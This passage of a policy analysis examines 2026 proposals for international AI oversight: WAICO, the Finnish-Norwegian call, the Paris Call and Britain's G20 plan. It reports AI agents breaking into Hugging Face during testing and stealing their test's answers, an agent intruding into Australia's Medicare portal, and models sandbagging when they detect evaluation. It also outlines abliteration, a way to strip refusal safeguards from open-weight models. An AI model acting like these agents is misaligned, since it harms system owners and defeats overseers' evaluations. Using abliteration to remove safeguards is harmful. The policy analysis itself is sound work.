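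WAICO may also take money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. The council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's purposes. The effectiveness of this safeguard depends on how the council applies it. A Chinese AI company could in principle help fund WAICO and then sell its products through WAICO's matching platform. This conflict of interest would be awkward for a development body, and it would disqualify WAICO from judging whether the company's model was dangerous if it were ever given that role. Critics have raised similar concerns about the donors to the UN's Scientific Panel.

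### Progress since July

China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia followed on 18 November, when its government published a resolution, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, accepting the agreement. According to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, the resolution instructs the foreign ministry to notify China. Treaties generally treat acceptance as equivalent to ratification, so the agreement needs only one more state to enter into force.

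Until then, there is no council to hold a first meeting. Xinhua reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed the ratification on 9 November but still described WAICO as an organization in preparation. He promised to push for it to begin operating and said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. He did not mention safety incidents or warnings, although the Hugging Face breach and the Australian intrusion were well known by then.

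### The case for WAICO

The best argument for WAICO is that most of its members have had little say elsewhere. The G7 and the evaluation network are small groups. Of the 16 original signatories in the table, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had joined the Bletchley Declaration. A November commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily complained that developing countries were seriously under-represented in AI governance and that existing arrangements were fragmented. WAICO would give each member a vote in a standing organization with its own staff and budget.

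Guterres supported this argument at the Shanghai conference. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, and added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Guterres's welcome makes it harder to portray WAICO as hostile to the UN, but does not commit the UN to anything, and his term ends this month.

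Capacity-building can also improve safety. Even Australia, a rich country with an experienced cyber security center, was slow to act on OpenAI's warning. A government without specialists might not understand such a warning. If WAICO trained officials to investigate AI incidents and paid for the tools they need, their governments would be better able to understand and act on warnings, though another body would have to run the warning system. Courses on using AI in farming or public services may be more valuable to many members, but they would not improve early warning.

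### A rival to the United Nations?

Tanner and colleagues describe China's ambition as an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. Magliveras similarly says that WAICO is multilateral in form, but that one state devised it and has so far carried it out. He relays a suggestion that China will use it to influence debates at the UN. A bloc of 38 states that had already agreed on a text in Shanghai could influence those debates, particularly if other countries had no common position.

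China replies that it supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance, and the agreement supports this claim by listing convergence with the UN's work among WAICO's functions. The objection also overstates how much there is for WAICO to compete with, since the UN's Global Dialogue is only a place for discussion. Magliveras, who harshly criticizes the UN's record on AI, thinks WAICO could even produce binding rules that the UN might later draw on. This seems optimistic, because the functions he lists involve coordination and consensus rather than lawmaking. WAICO is more likely to become a serious rival if the Dialogue lapses after May 2027, because governments that want a regular intergovernmental forum on AI would then have fewer options.

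### One frontier power

For early warning, WAICO's membership is a bigger problem than its relations with the UN. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. The Hugging Face breach, the Australian intrusion and the encryption warning all involved American companies' models. WAICO could have asked those companies for information, but no member government could have compelled them to provide it. Magliveras expects several Western states never to join, partly because the EU has its own AI law, and he thinks WAICO's promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America.

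Chinese experts blame other countries. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy under China's industry ministry, wrote in an article quoted by Yicai that certain countries had turned to deregulation, export controls and a retreat from multilateralism, and that they treat AI as a tool of rivalry rather than something to govern together. WAICO is formally open to the United States, and the evaluation network is just as incomplete because it has no Chinese member. But formal openness does not give WAICO evidence from American laboratories, and a US government that opposes global rules is unlikely to join an organization whose headquarters, founding text and first ratification all come from China, its main competitor.

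China has no formal veto. Its influence would come from hosting the secretariat, supplying much of the technology and probably paying a large share of the costs. Members that rely on Chinese models might hesitate to ask hard questions about them, especially in a body meant to give members better access to those models.

WAICO could do the most for safety by helping its members learn quickly about serious flaws in Chinese open-weight models, which many of them are likely to use. The council could adopt a voluntary practice under which China tells members about such flaws within a fixed number of days. The Chinese government would have to send these notices itself unless it relaxed its law on sharing software flaws.

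## The Finnish-Norwegian call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its most ambitious idea is an institution that would bring governments together when an AI model becomes dangerously capable, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. WAICO has a founding treaty but no such task. The call proposes only that UN members explore creating the new institution.

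Støre had explained his motives a few days earlier, arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He recruited other leaders partly by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes that Canada would take part, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Carney had his own idea for a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

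### The three demands

The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The leaders make one demand each of companies, governments and the UN's members:

1. **Testing.** Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
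2. **Standards and incident reports.** Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. **An institution.** UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore founding a body that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together whenever a model crosses a capability threshold.

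The leaders call the tests mandatory but ask the companies to set them up. A test is mandatory only if someone can penalize a company for skipping it, which would take a law. A duty to test also would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the breach happened during testing before release. It might even lead to more tests of that kind. Outside evaluators could have helped if they had been able to see how OpenAI ran the test as well as the results.

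The leaders do not define a "serious" incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or say who should receive the report. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was among the first to sign, and two days later he told the public about the OpenAI agent's intrusion into his government's Medicare portal. Because the intrusion did little damage, a government could reasonably have decided that it was not serious enough to report.

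Stubb went further than the call, which only asks UN members to explore the idea of such international bodies. In the press release for the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he urged members to act to create them. The call's softer wording probably made it easier for governments to sign.

### Who signed and who did not

At publication, the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports wrongly count 22 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The first 20 countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

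By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that France joined on 23 September and that 26 countries and the Commission had signed by 25 September. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had still not signed. Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states.

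Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed WAICO's founding agreement, so the coalition is not purely Western. It also includes at least six of the evaluation network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Singapore. These six could start on common tests without founding a new institution. But the coalition cannot order American or Chinese developers to open their laboratories.

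### How developers define capability thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that call for extra protection when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. According to the news site CoinGeek, a campaign for international "red lines" cited these frameworks as evidence that limits on AI are feasible.

The companies watch for similar dangers, chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but they do not draw the lines in the same place. The versions in force during 2025 defined the danger from automated research as follows:

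| Developer | When the model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. "Critical": it can improve itself through fully automated research |
| Anthropic | It can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Google DeepMind | Its use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

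A model could cross one of these thresholds and not the others. OpenAI's lower threshold depends on how useful the model is to staff, Anthropic's on whether it can replace a worker, and Google DeepMind's on the pace of a whole field. No single test score can show whether a model has crossed any of them. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

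Governments have tried to agree on common thresholds before. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to identify the points at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They hoped to discuss proposals before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but the Paris summit of February 2025 adopted no thresholds. In September 2025 the red lines campaign asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. CeSIA, a French AI safety center that helped organize the campaign, pointed out that developers themselves described their latest models as approaching dangerous thresholds.

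A compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, is easier to agree on because it is a single number, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

### Who would declare a threshold crossed

The signatories leave this open. The developer would know first, but it would have reasons to keep quiet if an announcement could bring 26 governments together to discuss restricting its product. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organizations had signed by 28 September, says that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Its signatories want governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also want auditors, not companies, to decide what to test, and to be free to publish what they find.

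The developer's home government could make the declaration instead. In the United States, CAISI already tests several companies' models. But a government might hesitate to announce that a company on its soil had built something dangerous, particularly if it wanted its own intelligence services to have the ability. Rivals might also suspect that a declaration was meant to hold back a foreign competitor.

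An international institution would be more credible to other countries, but it would need access to unreleased models, which no international body has. A compromise might be to let any of the three raise the alarm and have a standing group of evaluators from several countries check it within a fixed number of days. The evaluation network has the right experts for that group, but it doesn't include the Chinese ones.

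### What evidence would count

Dangerous-capability tests would provide most of the evidence, but they are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails a test may pass later with better instructions, more computing time or better tools. It may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

Developers have therefore sometimes acted before a danger was confirmed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. An international body would have to decide whether to wait for proof or act on doubt. If it waited, it might meet too late, but if it acted whenever nobody could rule out the danger, it might have to meet for almost every new frontier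 model. It could ask technical experts to meet when there was doubt and ministers only after confirmation.

Some of the evidence would be dangerous to share, because a detailed account of how a model designed a pathogen or broke a cipher could help anyone who read it. Even after a bare announcement, other developers would know that the ability is within reach. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced the encryption weaknesses in December. Dozens of governments meeting together would find it hard to keep such details secret.

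### What the meeting could decide

Even the purpose of the meeting has caused confusion. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduced a fact box from the Norwegian news agency NTB that described the institution as summoning states that cross the limits. In the English text, states meet when AI capabilities cross a threshold. An institution that called individual governments to account would need much more authority.

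The signatories do not explain what the assembled states could do. The easiest decision would be to protect themselves without needing the developer's consent, for example by patching software before a model with strong hacking skills became widely available. They could also agree to keep the model off their markets until it passed certain tests. The EU already has the power to restrict a general-purpose model, and the developer would find it harder to ignore a demand the EU made jointly with other countries. The states could also ask the developer to stop training the model or using it internally, but only the developer's home government could force it to comply.

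All of this takes time, so states would have to meet before a model became truly dangerous. If an ability grows at a steady rate, the threshold has to satisfy:

*threshold ≤ dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)*

The lead time includes the gap between tests as well as the time to confirm a result, hold the meeting and put the decisions into effect. Suppose it is six months and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The divisor is then about 3.2, the factor by which the ability grows in six months. If experts considered a model dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 60 hours, states would have to meet when it could complete tasks that take about 19 hours. Abilities can also jump suddenly, which would call for a larger margin. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's "yellow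 lines" follow the same logic.

If the threshold were set early, delegates would be discussing a model that was not yet dangerous and that its developer could truthfully defend as safe. After several such meetings, ministers might stop coming.

### Thresholds crossed unnoticed or before release

A model can cross a threshold between tests, in a field nobody tested, or after release when users connect it to new tools. No meeting would then take place, and the first sign would probably be an incident. By then it would be too late to withdraw an open-weight model. Repeating tests after release would catch some of these cases, but the call mentions only testing before release.

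Governments have the best chance to act if a model crosses a threshold before release, because its developer still controls every copy. But outsiders know least about the model at that stage, and it already poses risks. Thieves can steal the weights, agents can escape from tests, and the company may use the model to build a more capable one. AI Safety Connect wants developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements even when only their own staff use them. Requiring companies to report a crossed threshold within days, whether or not they plan to release the model, would fit the purpose of the call better than a test just before launch.

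### Capability or incident as the trigger

The alternative is to convene states after an incident. The three main cases of 2026 would have fared differently under each trigger:

| Case | If a dangerous capability is the trigger | If an incident is the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Possibly before the breach, if tests had shown that the agents could break into well-defended systems | Yes, after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion |
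| Australian intrusion | Probably not, because the agent was doing ordinary research | Yes, if the definition covers minor harm, but only after OpenAI's notice twelve weeks later |
| Encryption weaknesses | Yes, as soon as the companies confirmed what their models had found | No, because nobody had come to harm |

An incident is easier to prove than a dangerous capability because it leaves logs and victims, and an outsider such as Hugging Face can discover it without the developer's help. It also does more to persuade reluctant governments. But for a stolen model or a new pathogen, a meeting held after the incident may be too late to prevent the worst harm. A capability trigger can give warning before any harm occurs, but it depends on tests that developers largely control.

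A good system would use both evidence of capabilities and reports of serious incidents. The call asks governments to share incident reports, but it links the meeting of states only to capability thresholds. The sponsors could fix this with a short clause, for example one allowing any state affected by a serious incident to request a meeting.

### Objections and replies

The call is not legally binding. "There is no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions," Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026). He called it a promise to want rules rather than actual rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that Støre cannot control what an American company develops by signing the call. He thought the call was further evidence that Europe prefers regulating to innovating, though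 he accepted that such appeals might matter in the long run.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, supports the call's direction but wants binding measures. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), called the proposed institution and an offer by AI companies to admit inspectors "excellent first steps" in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*. But he saw an urgent need for "independent, binding oversight" and warned governments not to shield companies from liability. He also wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, until researchers have made it safe. The leaders' text does not mention such a limit.

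Four days earlier, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), had urged stricter measures in response to the whole week's debate at the UN. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, he called on every country to require licences before companies develop or release AI systems, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

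The signatories made these demands without promising to do anything in their own countries, a weakness that has little to do with the absence of the United States and China. Canada or Germany could, without waiting for a UN institution, require independent tests of any frontier model sold to its citizens. Such a law would not cover research inside a laboratory in California, but the threat of losing several large markets could persuade a company to admit evaluators. However, a country that shut out a leading model would also deny it to its own businesses.

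Norway's digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, had faced a version of the objection on the day of the launch, when he was asked on the radio what an appeal would change. He conceded the point but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries led the research. Eriksen reports that Støre has acknowledged that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China. President Trump rejected international governance of AI in the same week.

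The call cannot restrain a developer, but a binding treaty among the same countries could not have done so directly either. Its value depends on whether those countries use it to prepare something more exact. AI Safety Connect's signatories, who include FLI, accordingly asked more countries to join the call and all of them to immediately start negotiating international thresholds and an authority that could verify them.

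### What followed

On 6 November, at a ministerial meeting in Copenhagen, Micaelsen announced that the safety of the most advanced AI models would be Norway's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Norway will use the chairmanship to follow up on the call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The announcement did not include a draft of the institution or a list of thresholds.

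Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, all but Sweden and Lithuania, were among the first signatories. The group is small and its members often work together, so it could agree fairly quickly on a common form for incident reports, a list of contacts and a shared team of evaluators. It could also draft thresholds for others to criticize. But none of the eight is home to a leading frontier developer, so the group would still need companies or larger governments to supply the evidence.

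Finland also joined the Paris Call on 9 November, with Stubb taking part by video (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). Canada's government published the text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

Three days later Norway reached an understanding with Britain, which had not signed the September call. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, plan to share methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks. The two governments will also look for ways their international initiatives can reinforce each other. The statement creates no legal obligations, but it may help Norway reach other governments that did not sign the call. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants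 to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Japan and India.

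## The Paris Call on testing and incident alerts

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration with no legal force. Seven weeks earlier, in the Finnish-Norwegian call, political leaders had set out what they wanted from companies. In Paris, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other companies made their own promises, which included building ways to shut down their models and supporting early-warning systems.

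French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron announced afterwards that they had all committed to three priorities: better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. This overstated the agreement, since *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions but the United States did not sign.

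### Who signed and who did not

The Prime Minister of Canada published the first list of signatories and noted that the declaration remained open to others. The Dutch government published a slightly different list the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| | First list, 9 November | Differences in the Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
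| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | Omits Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | Omits all four |

The Dutch government did not explain why it left out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, so it is unclear whether the company withdrew. LawZero is Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organization, and Ifri is a French institute for international relations.

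All six of the first states had also backed the Finnish-Norwegian call, although France was not an original signatory, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes. Australia, Germany and the European Commission also backed that call but are on neither Paris list.

The most important non-signatories are the United States, China, Google and Meta. No Chinese developer signed, although Z.ai had joined the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not, so no state in the Paris Call has full legal authority over the companies whose models caused most of the concern in 2026.

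### Common tests and published findings

Governments, researchers and developers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to build on existing frameworks and include shared technical standards and testing methods that keep up with new models. It should focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of more independent or misaligned models, including loss of control. The signatories expect the evaluation network to help make results comparable and available to countries in more regions.

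They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could include protocols for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

A standard format would help governments that cannot test models themselves, because small differences in method can change a result a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. If one company gives the model a single attempt and another gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success, the second will report:

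*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

A reader who did not know the number of attempts would think that the second company had built a far more dangerous model.

If the repository were fully open, developers might train their models on the tests and answers, deliberately or by accident, and agents could look them up. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained answers to the test they were taking. Evaluators would therefore have to keep some tests private and publish only the general method and results for those.

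The signatories do not define "non-sensitive", so whoever ran an evaluation will probably decide what to withhold. Such decisions are already disputed. In a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the British MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Companies can have good reasons for redacting, since a detailed description of a safeguard may help an attacker. But readers cannot judge those reasons unless someone independent has seen the full text.

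### The responsibilities of developers

The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life. "Competent national authorities" are to set or recognize the standards and oversee compliance, and independent third parties are to evaluate the models. Developers have no standards to comply with where no authority has set or recognized any. Those that sell in France, Finland or the Netherlands must follow the EU's AI Act, but Britain has no dedicated AI law.

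Developers of frontier models make three more specific promises:

- They will disclose what their models can do, along with their limitations and known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators.
- They will build fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The promise on independent evaluation has the most qualifications. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already gives evaluators brief access before a launch could say it complies without changing anything.

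The shutdown promise is firmer, and it covers models that many laws don't. It would have covered OpenAI's research prototype, which took part in the Hugging Face breach. But a shutdown mechanism would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI noticed the breach too late. The declaration mentions real-time monitoring only of a model's "emergent capabilities", meaning new abilities that appear as it develops. A company could monitor those closely and still not know that its agents were inside another company's servers.

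The promise also cannot apply to copies on other people's machines. This limits its value when it comes from companies such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which have published the weights of some of their models. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, for example through abliteration, a technique that takes little compute. The user compares the model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it answers them, finds a pattern linked to refusal, and edits the weights so that the model can hardly produce that pattern. The altered model answers dangerous requests and otherwise works much as before. Developers acknowledge this risk in the declaration and say they want to address it without losing the benefits of open-weight models, but they promise no particular measure.

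Governments recognize that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when it crosses borders. They want to protect those affected and give companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict, and a government could cite the passage to support either stricter liability or a limit on it.

### What the signatories agreed on alerts

The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" for preventing one failure from setting off others, and want to build them on existing arrangements such as those for cybersecurity incidents. They are more cautious about the details, saying only that they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

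| Question | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| What should people report? | "Serious cyber and AI control incidents" and other important early signs of serious harm | When an incident is serious, and what counts as an AI control incident |
| Who should tell whom? | Companies and governments, governments among themselves, and AI companies among themselves | Which government a company should tell, and which office within it |
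| How fast? | In a "timely" way | A number of hours or days, and the moment from which to count them |
| How will they protect sensitive information? | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | How recipients should handle security flaws, trade secrets and personal data in an alert |
| What happens after an alert? | Collective responses to emerging threats | Who confirms the alert and who coordinates the response |

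The most useful part is the inclusion of early signs, because many incident laws apply only after harm has occurred. The Call would probably cover the alarm that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June, two weeks before the main intrusion at Hugging Face. It would also cover the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, less than four weeks after they signed. In that case, the known warnings went from the companies to the US government and then to Britain, outside the Paris Call. There were good reasons for secrecy, and the companies may have found the weaknesses before they signed. Even so, they had no agreed way to warn Finland, Bahrain or the other signatories discreetly.

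The Australian intrusion shows why it matters who is notified. OpenAI could have told the American authorities promptly and still left Australia uninformed for twelve weeks. A simple rule would be to notify the affected country and the developer's home government at the same time, each through a contact named in advance.

In their firmest promise on reporting, governments commit to offering secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Whistleblowers need only have reasonable grounds for their concerns. Such a channel could help when a company knows of a danger and doesn't disclose it. However, a French or Canadian office could not by itself protect an engineer in California from dismissal, because American law would govern the case.

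### What companies add by signing

Company signatures make the declaration more practical than one signed only by governments, because companies hold most of the evidence needed for a warning and can start sharing it without waiting for legislation. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, were on opposite sides of the July breach, and both now support sharing information about such incidents. However, a developer cannot share information about its own agents' activity if it has not noticed that activity.

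Customers, investors and journalists can also check a company's conduct against its public promises. In some countries, consumer-protection law lets regulators act against a company that misleads the public about its practices. Phrases in the Paris Call such as "where appropriate" would make such a case hard to win.

But companies will sign only what they can accept. Much of the most heavily qualified wording concerns developers, though it is unclear who asked for the qualifications. Signing may also put a company at a disadvantage if it publishes its models' weaknesses while Google and Meta, which did not sign, can keep theirs private.

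### "Lacks teeth"

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, the French AI safety center that had campaigned for international red lines, said the declaration lacks effective enforcement. It contains no shared limits on risk, so a company can build a dangerous model and remain in good standing if it discloses the danger and has a way to shut the model down. The signatories also agreed on no penalties and set no dates for the common framework, the repository or the alert system. The companies that made the Seoul commitments did have a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks, but several missed it.

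The signatories' versions of the text differ on verification. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the word is missing from the Canadian version. No version explains who would verify what.

The best reply to CeSIA is that voluntary terms can start at once, while a treaty would take governments years to negotiate and ratify, and some of the companies that signed in Paris might have lobbied against it. A company needs nobody's permission to build a shutdown mechanism, and nine governments can exchange their duty officers' phone numbers in an afternoon. This defense depends on the signatories doing such things soon. A shared severity scale, a contact list and a first set of findings in the standard format would be good evidence of this, and none of them requires American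 or Chinese consent.

Britain has taken the clearest steps so far. Three days after the Paris meeting, it agreed with Norway to share methods for testing models. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. Both steps fit the Paris commitments, but Burnham presented his offer as part of a larger plan for the G20.

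### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, in 2027. In a September speech to the UN General Assembly, Burnham said he would put AI at the center of the presidency and work towards common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He raised the plan again at Macron's meeting, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

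Burnham gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
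4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's proposals have much in common with the Paris Call, but he went further on verification by suggesting that the experts could work inside the laboratories. They could then watch a test as it ran instead of reading the company's account of it later. In OpenAI's case, they might have questioned the decision to continue after the June alarm.

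According to Byrne's transcript, the matter had become more urgent for Burnham. The day before the hearing, the AI Security Institute had written to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". Burnham also told the MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

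The institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). These standards could settle what the Paris signatories left open, especially the deadline for an alert. The British government already favors a short deadline at home, where its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. A similar deadline for AI developers would need a different trigger, because an agent can escape from a test without attacking any essential service.

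The G20's main advantage over the Paris group is that the United States and China are members. Burnham has also discussed the risks with Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, whose parent company stayed out of the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the compact, and G20 agreements are not legally binding. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

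Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, although MPs want stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could end 2027 with neither a compact nor a law. It could reduce that risk by drafting the law alongside the standards. British authorities would then have rules to enforce when companies promise strict compliance, whatever the G20 decides.

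## The United States' case against global rules, and what it offers instead

The United States signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian call nor the Paris Call, although most frontier models are American. President Trump's administration rejects international rules for AI but offers other countries American technology, supply-chain partnerships and some coordination on security threats. At home it relies on voluntary agreements with developers, through which it may learn of dangers well before any other government does.

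### What American officials have said

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to a sympathetic account, Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. He was blunter at the New Delhi summit, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

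Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

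Kratsios's warning about drift does not rule out the dialogue itself. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the administration saw possible benefits in cooperating with other countries on some issues. It was already talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September the United States also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. American officials object mainly to international bodies that set rules, and much less to governments warning each other about dangers.

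### Innovation

Trump told the General Assembly he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Kratsios had argued in New Delhi that centralized, bureaucratic control would hold back innovation. The speed of AI development supports their argument. Dozens of governments would have to agree to change a limit written into a treaty, and by the time they did, the limit might block harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Slower innovation also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI could have helped to find, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident.

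Some AI executives have asked for global rules that would slow their own companies down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the risks now called for action by governments worldwide (Swartz, 2026, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*). Their support is limited evidence for such rules, because large companies can afford to comply with rules that might keep smaller competitors out of the market.

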